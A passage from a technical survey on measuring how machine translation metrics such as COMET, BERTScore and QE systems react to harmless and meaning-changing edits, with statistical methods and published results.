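which is the average fall for damaging edits minus the average fall for harmless ones. It is 0 for the constant metric, 10 for word overlap and 16.5 for the learned metric.

In 2021, Kanojia and colleagues used this gap to rank five QE systems. On Russian–English, MonoTransQuest, the strongest system, gave the original translations 0.81 on average, the meaning-preserving edits 0.78 and the meaning-altering edits 0.66. OpenKiwi, an older and weaker system, gave all three 0.78, so an invariance test alone would have ranked it first. For most language pairs, ranking the systems by the gap gave much the same order as ranking them by correlation with human ratings.

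The gap is also an average, so it can hide failures on particular kinds of edit. MonoTransQuest had a good overall gap, but its scores hardly changed when "not" was removed. On Sinhala and Nepali, OpenKiwi's gap was larger than its general quality would suggest, because it was good at detecting one error, source text copied without translation. Testers should therefore report the gap for each kind of edit, and standardise it before comparing metrics. The gap also grows if the tester chooses more drastic damaging edits.

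Tianxing He and colleagues use a pass/fail rule. A metric fails if the damaged set does not score below the clean set, and a set with 20% of each text cut off should score below one with 10% cut off. Karpinska and colleagues apply a similar rule to each sentence and give no credit for ties. Both rules work on any scale, but a metric can pass even if its score barely falls after a severe error.

To know whether a fall has the right size, one needs human ratings. Writing *q* for the human rating on the same scale as the metric, the excess penalty is the metric's fall minus the human fall:

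$$E_i = \big[f(h_i) - f(h_i')\big] - \big[q(h_i) - q(h_i')\big].$$

A positive value means the metric overpenalised the edit, and a negative value means it penalised the edit too little. For the damaging edits in the example, the average is −40 for the constant metric, −30 for word overlap and −22 for the learned metric.

*Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula with both scores scaled from 0 to 1. Fifteen annotators gave each kind of edit a penalty from 0 to 10. This takes much less work than rating every sentence, but it assumes that a given kind of edit does equal harm everywhere, which is doubtful for synonyms. Putting both scores on the same range also doesn't guarantee that their units are equal. If a metric scores nearly all real translations between 0.7 and 0.9, its score drops will look small next to the drops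 in human scores, even when it ranks everything correctly.

### Whether the order of translations survives

Many uses of a metric depend only on which of two texts scores higher. One can apply the same edit to translations *a* and *b* and count how often the order stays the same:

$$O = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\Big[\mathbf 1[f(a_j) > f(b_j)] = \mathbf 1[f(a_j') > f(b_j')]\Big],$$

where *m* is the number of pairs. An edit that makes both texts slightly clumsier shouldn't change which is better, which is why Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, rely mainly on order when testing reward models.

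In the example, word overlap keeps the order of both pairs after the edit, but the learned metric keeps the order of only one. It scored the two museum translations 84 and 82 before the edit, and 81 and 82 after it. Reversing such a small gap is a minor fault, so the original margin should also be reported. Word overlap passes because the edit changed both translations' scores equally. If only the better museum translation had said "shut", the two would have tied at 80, and competing systems do differ in wording this way. The constant metric also passes, because its ties remain ties. Catching this also requires counting how often the metric gives the higher score to the translation that people prefer.

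The change in correlation extends the comparison to the whole set:

$$\Delta\rho = \rho\big(f(h'), q(h')\big) - \rho\big(f(h), q(h)\big).$$

Pearson correlation falls from 1.00 to 0.45 for word overlap and from 0.78 to 0.64 for the learned metric, and it is undefined for the constant metric. On the Marathi data, COMET-22's rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.487 to 0.278, even though the mean had barely changed.

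This measure needs ratings for the edited texts. Salvin and Hingmire reused the ratings of the originals, assuming that a change of script leaves quality unchanged. The measure also does not detect uniform penalties, because subtracting ten points from every text's score leaves the correlation unchanged. Salvin and Hingmire prove that, for the same reason, no rescaling that keeps scores in the same order can restore a lost rank correlation.

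The table collects the results for the example. The first three rows and the order row use the harmless edits.

| Measure | Constant | Word overlap | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean change | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Mean change in standard deviations | undefined | 0 | −0.3 |
| Share of changes above 4 points | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gap between damaging and harmless edits | 0 | 10 | 16.5 |
| Pairs whose order survives | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
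| Metric's fall minus human fall, damaging edits | −40 | −30 | −22 |
| Change in correlation, harmless edits | undefined | −0.55 | −0.15 |

The learned metric is the most useful of the three, yet it comes last on mean change and on order. A fair report should give at least the share of large changes in each direction and the gap for each kind of edit. For rough edits, it should also compare the metric's drops with the drops in human scores.

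### Repeats, intervals and tests

When an edit involves a random choice, the tester should average the score changes over all versions of a sentence before doing any statistics. Twenty versions each of 100 sentences provide only 100 independent observations, because versions of the same sentence tend to have similar score changes.

The test should be paired, meaning that it works on the differences *dᵢ*. Suppose scores vary between sentences with a standard deviation of 10 points, while the changes have a standard deviation of only 2. With 100 sentences, the standard error of the mean change is 0.2 points in a paired test and 1.4 points if the two sets of scores are treated as unrelated, so only the paired test would clearly detect a one-point shift. The paired *t*-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test both use the differences, and the Wilcoxon test is less affected by a few extreme changes.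 Comparing two correlations that share the same human ratings also requires a test for dependent correlations, such as the Meng test that Salvin and Hingmire used.

A small *p*-value doesn't mean that a change is large. Kocmi and colleagues drew test sets of increasing size for the same pairs of systems and found that the score difference stayed about the same while the *p*-value kept shrinking. With enough sentences, even a harmless fall of 0.05 points becomes statistically significant. The opposite mistake is to call a metric invariant because a small test found no significant change. Showing invariance requires a confidence interval for the score change that lies entirely within a tolerance chosen beforehand, for example from −1 to +1 point.

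The bootstrap gives such an interval for any of these measures. One draws *n* sentences at random from the *n* in the test, allowing repeats, and recomputes the measure. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. All versions of a sentence must be drawn together, and sentences from the same document should be too if their scores are related.

Confidence intervals can change how we interpret a table. Zhang, Xu and colleagues used QE metrics to score pairs of equally good translations, one shorter than the other, and counted how often each metric scored the shorter one higher, with a tie counting as half. CometKiwi's average for translation out of English was 50.4%, close to the ideal 50%, but the figure was 41.8% for German and 57.5% for French. Both figures are compatible with no bias, because there were only about 90 pairs per language and direction, which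 gives a margin of roughly ten points either way. Without that margin, they would look like opposite biases cancelling out in the average.

Large tables also produce false alarms. Ten metrics, twelve kinds of edit and five languages make 600 tests, and at the usual 5% level about 30 would come out significant even if no edit had any effect. There are two common corrections:

- Holm's method limits the chance of even one false finding. It compares the smallest of *m* *p*-values with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first that fails.
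- The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. To keep that share at 10%, it finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest *p*-value is at most 0.10 × *k*/*m*, and accepts the *k* smallest.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, use Holm's method for their four main claims and Benjamini–Hochberg for the individual results of 25 LLM judges. They also compute the smallest effect they could reliably have detected for each result, about 2.8 times its standard error. The estimated effect was smaller than that in 36 of the 87 results they considered readable, and they call these results uninformative rather than evidence of no effect.

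### Judges that disagree with themselves

When TransRubric, an LLM judge, scores the same text repeatedly, its scores have a standard deviation of 3.31 points, so the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of about 4.7. If the noise is normally distributed, nearly 40% of unedited texts would show a change of more than 4 points when scored twice. This noise averages out in a mean change, but it inflates every measure that counts large changes or ignores their direction.

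The remedy is to score the unedited text twice and use the difference between those scores as a baseline. For the share of large changes, this gives

$$S_\tau^{\text{net}} = S_\tau^{\text{edited}} - S_\tau^{\text{repeat}} .$$

Bellibatlu and colleagues apply the same idea to verdicts. They reword the judge's instructions and leave the text it judges unchanged. They then measure how often the judge agrees with itself across the two wordings, and subtract how often it agrees with itself when the prompt is repeated exactly. When rating the coherence of summaries, Claude Haiku gave the same rating for 79% of items across wordings and for nearly 100% on identical prompts, so rewording lowered agreement by about 21 percentage points.

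The subtraction can mislead when a judge is very noisy. In one set-up, DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed with itself on 62.8% of items when the wording changed and 63.0% when the prompts were identical. The near-zero difference looks like perfect stability, but only because agreement was already so low that rewording could hardly reduce it. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret results where agreement on identical prompts is below 90%. A tester can also reduce the noise by averaging several scores for each version. With ten scores per version, the noise in a TransRubric difference falls from about 4.7 points to 1.5.

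### Typical edits and worst-case edits

Fixed edits follow a rule set in advance, such as replacing every "because" with "since", and the metric has no influence on which edits enter the test. Their average estimates how the metric behaves when texts vary in that way. Searched edits depend on the metric. A program tries many candidates and keeps the one that changes the score most. If 𝓔(*h*) is the set of allowed edits to *h*, the two approaches estimate different quantities:

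$$\text{typical fall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \operatorname*{mean}_{h' \in \mathcal E(h_i)}\big[f(h_i) - f(h')\big], \qquad \text{worst fall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_{h' \in \mathcal E(h_i)}\big[f(h_i) - f(h')\big].$$

The largest drop in score can be large even when the typical drop is zero, because the search discards edits that barely change the score. A successful attack therefore doesn't show that a metric usually penalizes synonyms too heavily, and a small average drop doesn't rule out a rewording that causes a large one.

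A search also finds only the worst case among the edits it can make. Huang and Baldwin recorded how often a search found a fluent edit that lowered a score by more than one standard deviation. CLARE, which uses a language model to replace, insert and merge words, succeeded on about 99% of translations for BERTScore and BLEURT but only about 20% for COMET, making COMET look the most robust of the three. A program that deletes words made it look the least robust, succeeding on 50–53% for COMET and 31–44% for the other two. Many of these edits also changed the meaning, so a large fall in score was not necessarily a mistake by the metric. Leiter and colleagues found the same problem in their own experiments and judged such attacks unsuitable for finding a metric's faults automatically.

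The choice of edits depends on how the metric will be used. Fixed edits are enough for a metric that compares finished systems, provided that nobody tuned those systems on it. A metric that selects among candidates or serves as a training reward should also be tested with searched edits, because selection and training are searches for high scores. The test should then search for wordings that raise the score without improving the text, as well as wordings that lower it.

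## Changing punctuation, articles, capitals and spelling

A simple rule can remove a comma, lower-case a name or misspell a word, and a reader can usually still understand the sentence. Because these edits are crude, a small drop in the score is fair. Most of the tests described here date from 2021 to 2023 and cover metrics that now have successors.

### Five quality estimation systems in 2021

Kanojia and colleagues tested five QE systems on data from WMT's 2020 shared task, using translations into English from Russian, Romanian, Estonian, Sinhala and Nepali. At least three professional translators had rated each translation, and the researchers edited only the good ones.

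Three of the systems belong to the TransQuest family, which is built on the multilingual encoder XLM-RoBERTa. MonoTransQuest joins the source and the translation into a single input. MultilingualTransQuest does the same but is trained on all the task's language pairs at once. SiameseTransQuest encodes the two texts separately and takes the cosine similarity of their vectors. OpenKiwi is an older recurrent network. SentSim is not trained on ratings and only compares the source and the translation by word and sentence similarity.

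Six kinds of edit were supposed to preserve the meaning:

- removing all punctuation
- replacing each punctuation mark with another at random
- removing all determiners (words like "the", "a" and "this")
- replacing each determiner with another at random
- putting random content words in capitals
- putting random content words in lower case

Eight other changes were supposed to alter the meaning: removing negation words, deleting a content word, duplicating one, replacing one, inserting a random word, swapping words for antonyms, having BERT rewrite the sentence, and submitting the source sentence untranslated.

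The table gives the average scores for unedited translations, meaning-preserving edits and meaning-altering edits, in that order. It also gives each system's Pearson correlation with human ratings on the full set of 2,000 sentences.

| System | Russian–English scores | Correlation | Romanian–English scores | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoTransQuest | 0.81, 0.78, 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.82, 0.80, 0.74 | 0.88 |
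| MultilingualTransQuest | 0.79, 0.75, 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.79, 0.74, 0.66 | 0.87 |
| SiameseTransQuest | 0.86, 0.85, 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.58, 0.57, 0.52 | 0.84 |
| OpenKiwi | 0.78, 0.78, 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.78, 0.75, 0.77 | 0.68 |
| SentSim | 0.54, 0.57, 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.78, 0.76, 0.72 | 0.77 |

On Russian–English, SiameseTransQuest is almost perfectly invariant to harmless edits, which lower its score by only 0.01. But damaging edits don't lower its score on average either, so it fails as a quality metric on these sentences. A likely reason is that it compresses each text into one vector before comparing them. It builds that vector by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each dimension across all the words, so deleting a word matters mainly in the dimensions where that word had the largest value. MonoTransQuest takes the source and the translation as a single input, so it can compare their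 individual words. The design can't be the whole explanation, though, because the SiameseTransQuest model for Romanian did separate harmless edits from damaging ones.

MonoTransQuest did well on average, but removing a negation or replacing a word with its antonym lowered its scores about as little as edits that keep the meaning. In one example, a man named Blackwood said that he "had not intended to offend Buddhism". Removing "not" reverses the meaning, but the score only fell from 0.83 to 0.82. Omitting or inserting words also lowered scores only slightly. The negation result holds for four of the five language pairs, since the Nepali set had only four sentences with a negation to remove.

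The Blackwood example scored 0.83 when the Russian source was submitted as its own translation. Kanojia et al. suggest that a multilingual encoder treats two copies of a sentence as equivalent unless its training included such cases. He et al. found the same weakness in COMET-QE, the version of COMET that uses no reference. On average, it scored untranslated German sentences at 0.126 and human translations of them at 0.114.

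For Romanian–English, ranking the systems by the gap between the two kinds of edit gave almost the same order as ranking them by human correlation, with only the top two swapped. Besides OpenKiwi's results on Sinhala and Nepali, the researchers name Estonian–English as an exception. SiameseTransQuest is another exception in the Russian averages, where it ranks third by correlation but last by the gap. The published correlations for Romanian and Sinhala are identical for four of the five systems, probably because of a copying error, so the Sinhala comparison deserves little weight.

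### Which of the edits really keep the meaning

These averages depend on each edit being in the right group, and several of the groupings are doubtful. The researchers give one example sentence for each edit, with its MonoTransQuest score. The unedited translation, about the UK party UKIP winning seats in the European Parliament, scored 0.81.

| Edit | Score |
|---|---|
| Punctuation removed | 0.79 |
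| Punctuation replaced at random | 0.69 |
| Determiners removed | 0.80 |
| Determiners replaced at random | 0.69 |
| Random words in lower case | 0.75 |

The two random replacements each lower the score by 0.12, and a human rater might well take off that much too. The new punctuation puts a full stop between the subject and its verb and ends the statement with a question mark. The new determiners produce "In such 2014 European Parliamentary elections" and "in those European Parliament". A reader can still work out what happened, but "such" and "those" refer to something the text hasn't mentioned. If the list of determiners includes "no" or "every", other random replacements could do more harm by reversing a claim or making it far too general.

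Removing determiners can reverse a sentence's meaning, because part-of-speech taggers usually count "no" as a determiner. For example, "there were no survivors" becomes "there were survivors". The researchers' list of negation words to remove also includes "no", so the same deletion could count as meaning-preserving in one test and meaning-altering in another.

One of the edits counted as damaging is also doubtful. Duplicating a word, as in "after realizing realizing it had caused widespread outrage", leaves the meaning intact, and Karpinska and colleagues classify repetition as a minor error. Putting edits in the wrong group lowers the average for harmless edits and raises it for damaging ones, which shrinks the gap between them. MonoTransQuest therefore probably separated meaning from form somewhat better than the table suggests. These mistakes don't affect its failure on negation, because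 that result comes from a single kind of edit.

Anyone repeating the test could keep the removals and the changes in capitalization, exclude "no" and other quantifiers, and collect human ratings for the random replacements.

### One mark at the end of a sentence

In *Pulling Out All The Full Stops*, Jwalapuram (2023) added or deleted one punctuation mark at the end of German, Japanese, Ukrainian and English sentences. The unedited sentence was the reference and the edited one was the hypothesis. For comparison, Jwalapuram also added a random character, which changes the last word. The table shows how many points each addition took off the score, with the learned metrics' scores multiplied by 100.

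| Added at the end | COMET, German | COMET, English | BLEURT, English | BERTScore, German | BERTScore, English | chrF, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 7.5 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Exclamation mark | 9.1 | 7.6 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Question mark | 24.9 | 18.2 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Random character | 32.2 | 25.3 | 7.8 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

The columns use different scales, so the drop from a random character is a better baseline for comparison. In English, an extra full stop lowered COMET scores about a quarter as much as a random character did, and BLEURT scores about half as much. BERTScore, unlike the other two, fell more for the full stop than for the random character in German (1.7 times as much), Japanese and Ukrainian. A full stop lowered COMET scores by only 0.8 points in Ukrainian, so a result for one language may not hold for another.

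Jwalapuram's conclusion that the metrics are not robust is only partly fair. A question mark can turn a statement into a question, so a larger penalty for it makes sense. Sentences without a final punctuation mark are often headlines, and adding a full stop to a headline slightly breaks convention.

The score drops after deletion are harder to justify. Deleting question marks lowered COMET's scores by 12.2 points in English and 15.5 in German, even though "Is he coming" is still a question without the mark. Deleting full stops lowered them by 6.1 and 7.0 points, respectively.

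The set-up probably makes the results less typical of normal use, and scores may fall less on real translations. The test compares each text with itself, so an edit can only remove a match. COMET also received the same sentence as source, hypothesis and reference, a combination unlike its training data. Adding a full stop to one translation, "Deauthorize your e-book reader", lowered its COMET score by 1.9 points. Changing another from "Elon Musk lets Tesla shares rise" to "makes Tesla shares rise" lowered its score by only 0.8, although the edit changes who caused the rise.

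chrF hardly reacted to any of these edits, and Jwalapuram considers it more reliable for robustness tests. But in both German and English it took off the same amount for a harmless full stop as for a corrupted last word. It is stable here because one character is a small part of a sentence, so this says little about its ability to recognise harmless changes.

Final punctuation can affect real evaluations because the reference does not always end with the same mark as the source. In WMT's 2022 test sets, the two differed in up to 5% of the Ukrainian–English sentences and up to 10% of the Japanese–English ones. A system that copies the source's punctuation would lose points on those sentences.

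When Karpinska and colleagues removed the final punctuation mark from English translations, the 2021 version of COMET-QE scored the text without it higher in 88% of cases. PRISM-QE, which also uses no reference and scores text with a translation model, never scored the text without the mark higher. COMET-QE's scores changed only slightly, so the error would barely affect an average over a test set, but it could matter in reranking.

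### Missing articles and noisy punctuation

He et al. asked whether metrics penalise this kind of damage at all. They randomly removed a share of the articles from human-written texts or corrupted a share of the punctuation, at several strengths and with five random seeds. To compare strengths across different kinds of edit, they measured the noise ratio, the number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions divided by the length of the text. To pass, a metric had to give lower scores as the noise ratio rose.

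On single translated sentences, every metric passed both tests. The failures came on summaries of news articles:

- COMET-QE failed when articles were missing, while the version of COMET that reads a reference did better.
- ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, which count the word sequences that a summary shares with a reference, failed on noisy punctuation.
- The recall version of BARTScore also failed on noisy punctuation, and on several other tests of fluency.

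Each failure has a plausible explanation. COMET-QE was trained on translations, not on judging short summaries against whole articles. ROUGE programs usually strip punctuation before counting. BARTScore's recall version uses the summary only as input to a language model and measures the probability the model assigns to the reference. The model can often still predict the reference when the summary is badly punctuated.

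The pass/fail rule ignores the size of the penalty, but He and colleagues noticed one metric that seemed too harsh. MAUVE compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones. When it used the language model ELECTRA, it penalised missing articles and prepositions much more than other metrics did.

They also searched for edits that BERTScore fails to penalise. Changing "a 44 year old" to "an 44 year old" raised the score by 0.37%, and changing "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers" raised it by 0.28%. When they turned edits like these into general rules and applied them to the whole data set, the effect disappeared. The search found failures on particular sentences, so it doesn't show that BERTScore generally ignores articles or numbers.

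### Typing errors compared with severe errors

We can judge whether a metric penalizes typing errors too heavily by comparing those penalties with its penalties for worse errors. The DEMETR test set of Karpinska and colleagues allows this comparison. It contains 35 kinds of edit to English translations from ten languages, with about 1,000 examples of most kinds. Each kind has a severity label. Misspellings, missing letters, lower-casing, stray punctuation and repeated words are labelled minor, while wrong names, wrong numbers and reversed negations are labelled critical.

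COMET-QE gave the edited text a lower score in 90% of cases with minor errors but only 84% of cases with critical ones. The size of its penalties also did not match the severity of the errors. As a share of the penalty for an empty translation, the penalty was 0.46 to 0.72 for repeating the last word, depending on the number of repetitions, and 0.41 for swapping two neighbouring words, but only 0.16 for replacing a named entity or negating the sentence. COMET-QE also penalised misspellings more than a wrong name. When the researchers replaced the translation with an unrelated sentence, COMET-QE preferred the correct one only about half the time, which is no better than chance.

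COMET-QE was sensitive to repetition and spelling but not to unrelated sentences, which suggests that it mostly measured how well the English read. The researchers call its behaviour difficult to explain. This version was trained on MQM ratings, which record both meaning errors and typing errors, so the training data alone doesn't account for the behaviour.

BERTScore detected nearly all the errors but weighted some of them badly. Putting the whole sentence in lower case lowered the score by 0.33, and separating punctuation from the words with spaces lowered it by 0.26. A wrong number reduced it by only 0.044 and a wrong gender by 0.067. Lower-casing therefore had more than seven times the effect of a wrong number. Some difference is reasonable, since lower-casing can affect several words at once, but few human raters would agree with one that large. The other learned metrics showed milder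 forms of the same problem. COMET, for instance, was more sensitive to a repeated word than to an added word that changed the meaning.

### How one letter can change a whole word

BERTScore penalises lower-casing heavily, partly because of how language models split text into tokens. A model like BERT has a fixed vocabulary of words and pieces of words. A word in the vocabulary becomes one token. For any other word, the tokeniser takes the longest piece that matches the beginning of the word, then the longest that matches the beginning of what is left, and so on. *Layer or Representation Space* (Vu, Moosavi and Eger, 2022) gives the example of "pre-trained", which becomes "pre", "##train" and "##ed". The "##" marks a piece that continues a word.

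Suppose a small invented vocabulary contains "agreement", "agree", "ag", "##rem", "##ment" and "##ent". The word "agreement" is one token. Leaving out an "e" gives "agrement", which matches neither "agreement" nor "agree", so the tokeniser splits it into "ag", "##rem" and "##ent". The model then receives three different tokens, each with its own vector, and has to infer from context that together they mean the same as the original one.

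Now take the reference "They reached an agreement on the new budget last Friday", which has ten tokens, and score a hypothesis that differs only in the spelling "agrement". Assume that the nine other words match perfectly and that the best match for "agreement", and for each of the three pieces, has a similarity of 0.5. Then recall is 9.5/10 and precision is 10.5/12, so

$$F = \frac{2 \times 0.875 \times 0.95}{0.875 + 0.95} \approx 0.91 .$$

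If the hypothesis is spelled correctly but contains the wrong day, "Monday", it still has ten tokens. Names of weekdays occur in similar contexts, so their vectors have a high similarity, say 0.8. Precision, recall and *F* are then all 0.98. The typing error lowers *F* by 0.09, and the wrong day lowers it by 0.02. These similarities are invented, and in a real model either error would also change the vectors of the surrounding words. Still, the example shows how a metric can penalise a spelling mistake more than a factual one without any training that favours spelling.

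Capitals can also change how a word is split into tokens. A model that distinguishes upper and lower case may have a single token for "Parliament" but split "PARLIAMENT" into several. An uncased model converts all text to lower case first, so it ignores every change to capitals, including errors. XLM-RoBERTa, which TransQuest and most versions of COMET use, splits words by a different procedure, but a misspelling can still change the resulting tokens.

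### Heavy character noise and BERTScore

Vu and colleagues measured how much character errors can harm BERTScore. They took translations into English from seven languages and damaged the references in five ways: inserting stray symbols, removing vowels, replacing letters with neighbours on the keyboard, respelling words as they sound, and substituting characters that look similar. At the highest level, each letter had a 30% chance of being changed, so about 83% of five-letter words would contain at least one change, far more than in ordinary careless typing.

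They then compared BERTScore based on BERT with BERTScore based on ByT5, a model that reads bytes instead of word pieces. With ByT5, the missing "e" in "agrement" removes one byte and leaves the rest unchanged. The table shows the average Kendall correlation with human judgements before and after the researchers replaced characters with lookalikes at the 30% level. A layer is one processing step of the model, and BERTScore can take its vectors from any layer.

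| Model and layer | No noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, layer 9 (default) | 0.318 | 0.033 |
| BERT-base, layer 1 | 0.284 | 0.174 |
| ByT5-small, layer 1 (default) | 0.290 | 0.264 |
| ByT5-large, layer 30 (default) | 0.319 | 0.036 |
| ByT5-large, layer 1 | 0.285 | 0.262 |

With its default settings, BERTScore on BERT became almost useless. ByT5-large fell just as far with vectors from its 30th layer, even though it reads bytes, and held up well only with vectors from its first layer. Vu and colleagues suggest that noise spreads as each layer mixes information from neighbouring tokens, so the vectors become less meaningful in later layers. That mixing also lets a model use context, and on clean text the first layer gave lower correlations for both BERT-base and ByT5-large.

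The default layers were chosen for having the highest correlation on clean WMT data, but they fail badly on noisy text. The other kinds of damage showed the same pattern. Because the noise was in the reference, the test shows how a metric behaves when it compares good and bad translations with a damaged text, not how many points a translation would lose for one typing error.

### Later metrics

Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues (2025) tested similar edits in *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization*. They added noise to human texts in six Indian languages and scored the results with COMET. Their edits included changing characters and randomly inserting or deleting stop words (common words with little meaning of their own). For translation, shuffling words within a window of four lowered COMET's scores most. Negation had a large effect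 in Tamil and Telugu but little effect in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Gujarati. COMET is therefore also insensitive to negation, at least in some languages, as MonoTransQuest was in 2021.

*REBEAL* (2026) comes closest to repeating the spelling tests on newer regression metrics. It reverses or deletes characters in 30%, 60% or 90% of the reference. The next table shows the average fall in score from this noise and from swapped names, which the benchmark also applies at three levels. Scores are out of 1 for xCOMET-XXL and out of 25 for MetricX-24-XXL.

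| Damage to the reference | xCOMET-XXL | MetricX-24-XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Character noise, low | 0.214 | 6.19 |
| Character noise, medium | 0.295 | 7.92 |
| Character noise, high | 0.468 | 10.2 |
| Swapped names, low | 0.015 | 0.70 |
| Swapped names, medium | 0.070 | 1.22 |
| Swapped names, high | 0.129 | 2.07 |

*REBEAL* counts a worse score as a success, but in a test of invariance it is a fault, because the misspellings are in the reference and the translation hasn't changed. Both metrics also take the source as input, so they could in principle have used it when the reference was damaged. Yet even the lowest level of noise worsened a translation's score by about a fifth of the scale for xCOMET and a quarter for MetricX.

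The levels for noise and names are not equivalent, because character noise affects a large part of the reference, while the lowest level of swapping may change only one name. We can therefore learn little about single errors from a ratio between the two. It is also doubtful that noise at 90% preserves the meaning, especially in Chinese, one of the three target languages, where a single character can be a whole word.

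The noise affected comparisons between systems much less. When the benchmark ranked nine translation systems with clean and with misspelled references, at most 2 of the 36 pairs changed order, and Kendall's correlation between the two rankings was at least 0.92. All nine systems were scored against the same misspelled references, so their scores fell together. Typing errors in the systems' own output would not cancel out, because some systems make more than others.

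## Replacing words

Unlike a misspelling, a synonym may share no letters with the original word, so a metric can treat the two words alike only if its model has learned that they mean the same thing in that sentence. Learned metrics are supposed to be good at this. Testing them requires replacements that keep the meaning, and each method of producing them introduces different kinds of errors.

### Five ways to find a replacement

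The table lists the main methods, with an invented example of how each can change the sentence "The meeting was postponed to Friday because the director is ill."

| Method | How it chooses a word | Typical wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym dictionary | looks up the original word | "because the conductor is ill" |
| Neighbours in embedding space | takes words with similar vectors | "postponed to Thursday" |
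| Mask filling | hides the word and has a language model guess it | "because the director is away" |
| Prompted language model | asks for a synonym that fits | "The meeting got pushed to Friday because the boss is ill" |
| Search against the metric | tries many candidates and keeps the one that lowers the score most | whichever error above costs the most points |

Looking up "director" in WordNet doesn't identify which sense the sentence uses. The results include "conductor" because some directors lead orchestras.

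Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts and so have similar vectors, as do the days of the week. One remedy, counter-fitting, moves the vectors of known synonyms closer together and those of known opposites further apart. It does little to separate "Thursday" from "Friday", because they are neither synonyms nor opposites.

In mask filling, the model predicts a hidden word from the words around it, so the replacement fits the context but may not keep the original meaning. In the table's example, "away" fits as well as "ill" does, so a fluency check would accept it.

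A prompted language model can read the original word in its context, so it should rarely confuse two senses of a word. It is more likely to change the tone or alter other words it should have left alone. Comparing the two versions word by word catches the extra changes, but someone still has to judge the tone.

Search needs another method to supply its candidates, and it makes that method's mistakes more common in the final test set. If nineteen candidates are good synonyms and the twentieth changes the meaning, a good metric will lower its score most for the twentieth, and the search will keep that one.

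### Synonyms, contractions and numbers

The simplest tests use fixed substitutions. In 2021, Sai and colleagues included two templates that should leave a score unchanged. One swaps synonyms, such as "delicious" and "tasty", and the other contracts phrases, such as "We are" to "We're". They took synonyms from WordNet and the language model RoBERTa, and compared each metric's change in score with the penalty their annotators had set for that kind of edit. Across all their templates, which also covered damaging edits, the changes in score often differed from the annotators' penalties.

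Contractions are a cleaner test than synonyms. "We're" means the same as "We are" in any sentence, although it is less formal, whereas a synonym from WordNet or RoBERTa may change the meaning. A contraction also changes how a metric splits the text. BERT's tokeniser turns "We are" into two tokens and "We're" into three, so BERTScore has to match different tokens even though the words are the same.

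Numbers have the same advantage, since "34" and "thirty-four" are equal by definition. In *Exploring Robustness of Machine Translation Metrics*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2022) built 721 Chinese–English test cases. About half concern numbers, and most of the rest concern dates, names, technical terms and units. They call different ways of writing the same item synonyms. Each case has a source, a reference, a correct translation and an incorrect one. In one case, the reference mentions "34" meteorites from Mars, the correct translation has "thirty-four" and the incorrect one has "30". A metric passes if it scores the correct translation higher.

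In one group of number cases, the correct and incorrect translations write their numbers in the same format, so only the value differs. In another, the correct translation uses a different format from the reference, while the incorrect one uses the same format as the reference, as in the meteorite example. Chen and colleagues report τ, the number of passes minus the number of failures, divided by the total. The table converts this to the share of passes, (1 + τ)/2, for some of the 28 metrics they tested. The last column covers separate cases in which the incorrect translation reverses a negation or affirmation.

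| Metric | Same format | Different format | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 33% | 21% | 38% |
| BERTScore | 82% | 30% | 79% |
| COMET-20 | 51% | 22% | 84% |
| COMET-22 | 87% | 45% | 95% |
| CometKiwi | 71% | 46% | 97% |
| BLEURT-20 | 84% | 74% | 86% |
| MetricX XXL, trained on MQM | 97% | 94% | 98% |

BERTScore usually scored the right number higher than a wrong one when both had the same format. When the right number was spelled out and the wrong one was in digits like the reference, it scored the wrong number higher in 70% of cases. With the same change, COMET-22's accuracy fell from 87% to slightly below chance. Both metrics therefore gave more weight to matching format than to matching value.

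CometKiwi's pass rate also fell, though it doesn't use the reference. This may be because the Chinese source often uses digits too. In the meteorite case, the source contains "34", so the incorrect "30" looks more like the source than "thirty-four" does.

Chen and colleagues then put every number from 1 to 100 into the meteorite sentence. BERTScore handled "thirty-four" better when the rest of the translation matched the reference exactly. When other words also differed from the reference, as they do in real translations, BERTScore scored most of the wrong numerals above "thirty-four". BLEURT did well in both conditions.

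Chen and colleagues point out that translation systems seldom get numbers wrong, so a metric will rarely have to compare "thirty-four" with "30". More often, a system will unfairly lose points for writing "thirty-four" instead of "34". Even in 2022, not all learned metrics had this weakness, since the largest MetricX models nearly always passed the test. The test also covers only things that people can write in several standard ways, so a metric that passes it could still fail when "sick" replaces "ill".

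*Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* (2022) tested metrics on unedited translations, judging each translation by whether a program could use it for a further task, such as answering a question. In cases where a metric wrongly rejected a translation, over 48% of the errors came from its failure to accept synonyms or paraphrases of the reference. This suggests that synonyms are a leading cause of unfairly low scores. The figure doesn't measure how often a synonym causes one, because the sample contains only cases where the metric had already failed.

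### Searching for the worst replacement

Huang and Baldwin ran the largest of these experiments in 2023. They took 19,000 German–English translations, 500 from each system in the WMT competitions of 2012, 2017 and 2022. For each translation, they searched for a small edit that lowered a metric's score by more than one standard deviation of its scores for the unedited translations. They attacked three metrics: BERTScore with RoBERTa-large, a compact version of BLEURT-20, and the 2020 version of COMET.

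They used four search methods:

- CLARE replaces, inserts and merges words by mask filling, and keeps the edits that affect the score most.
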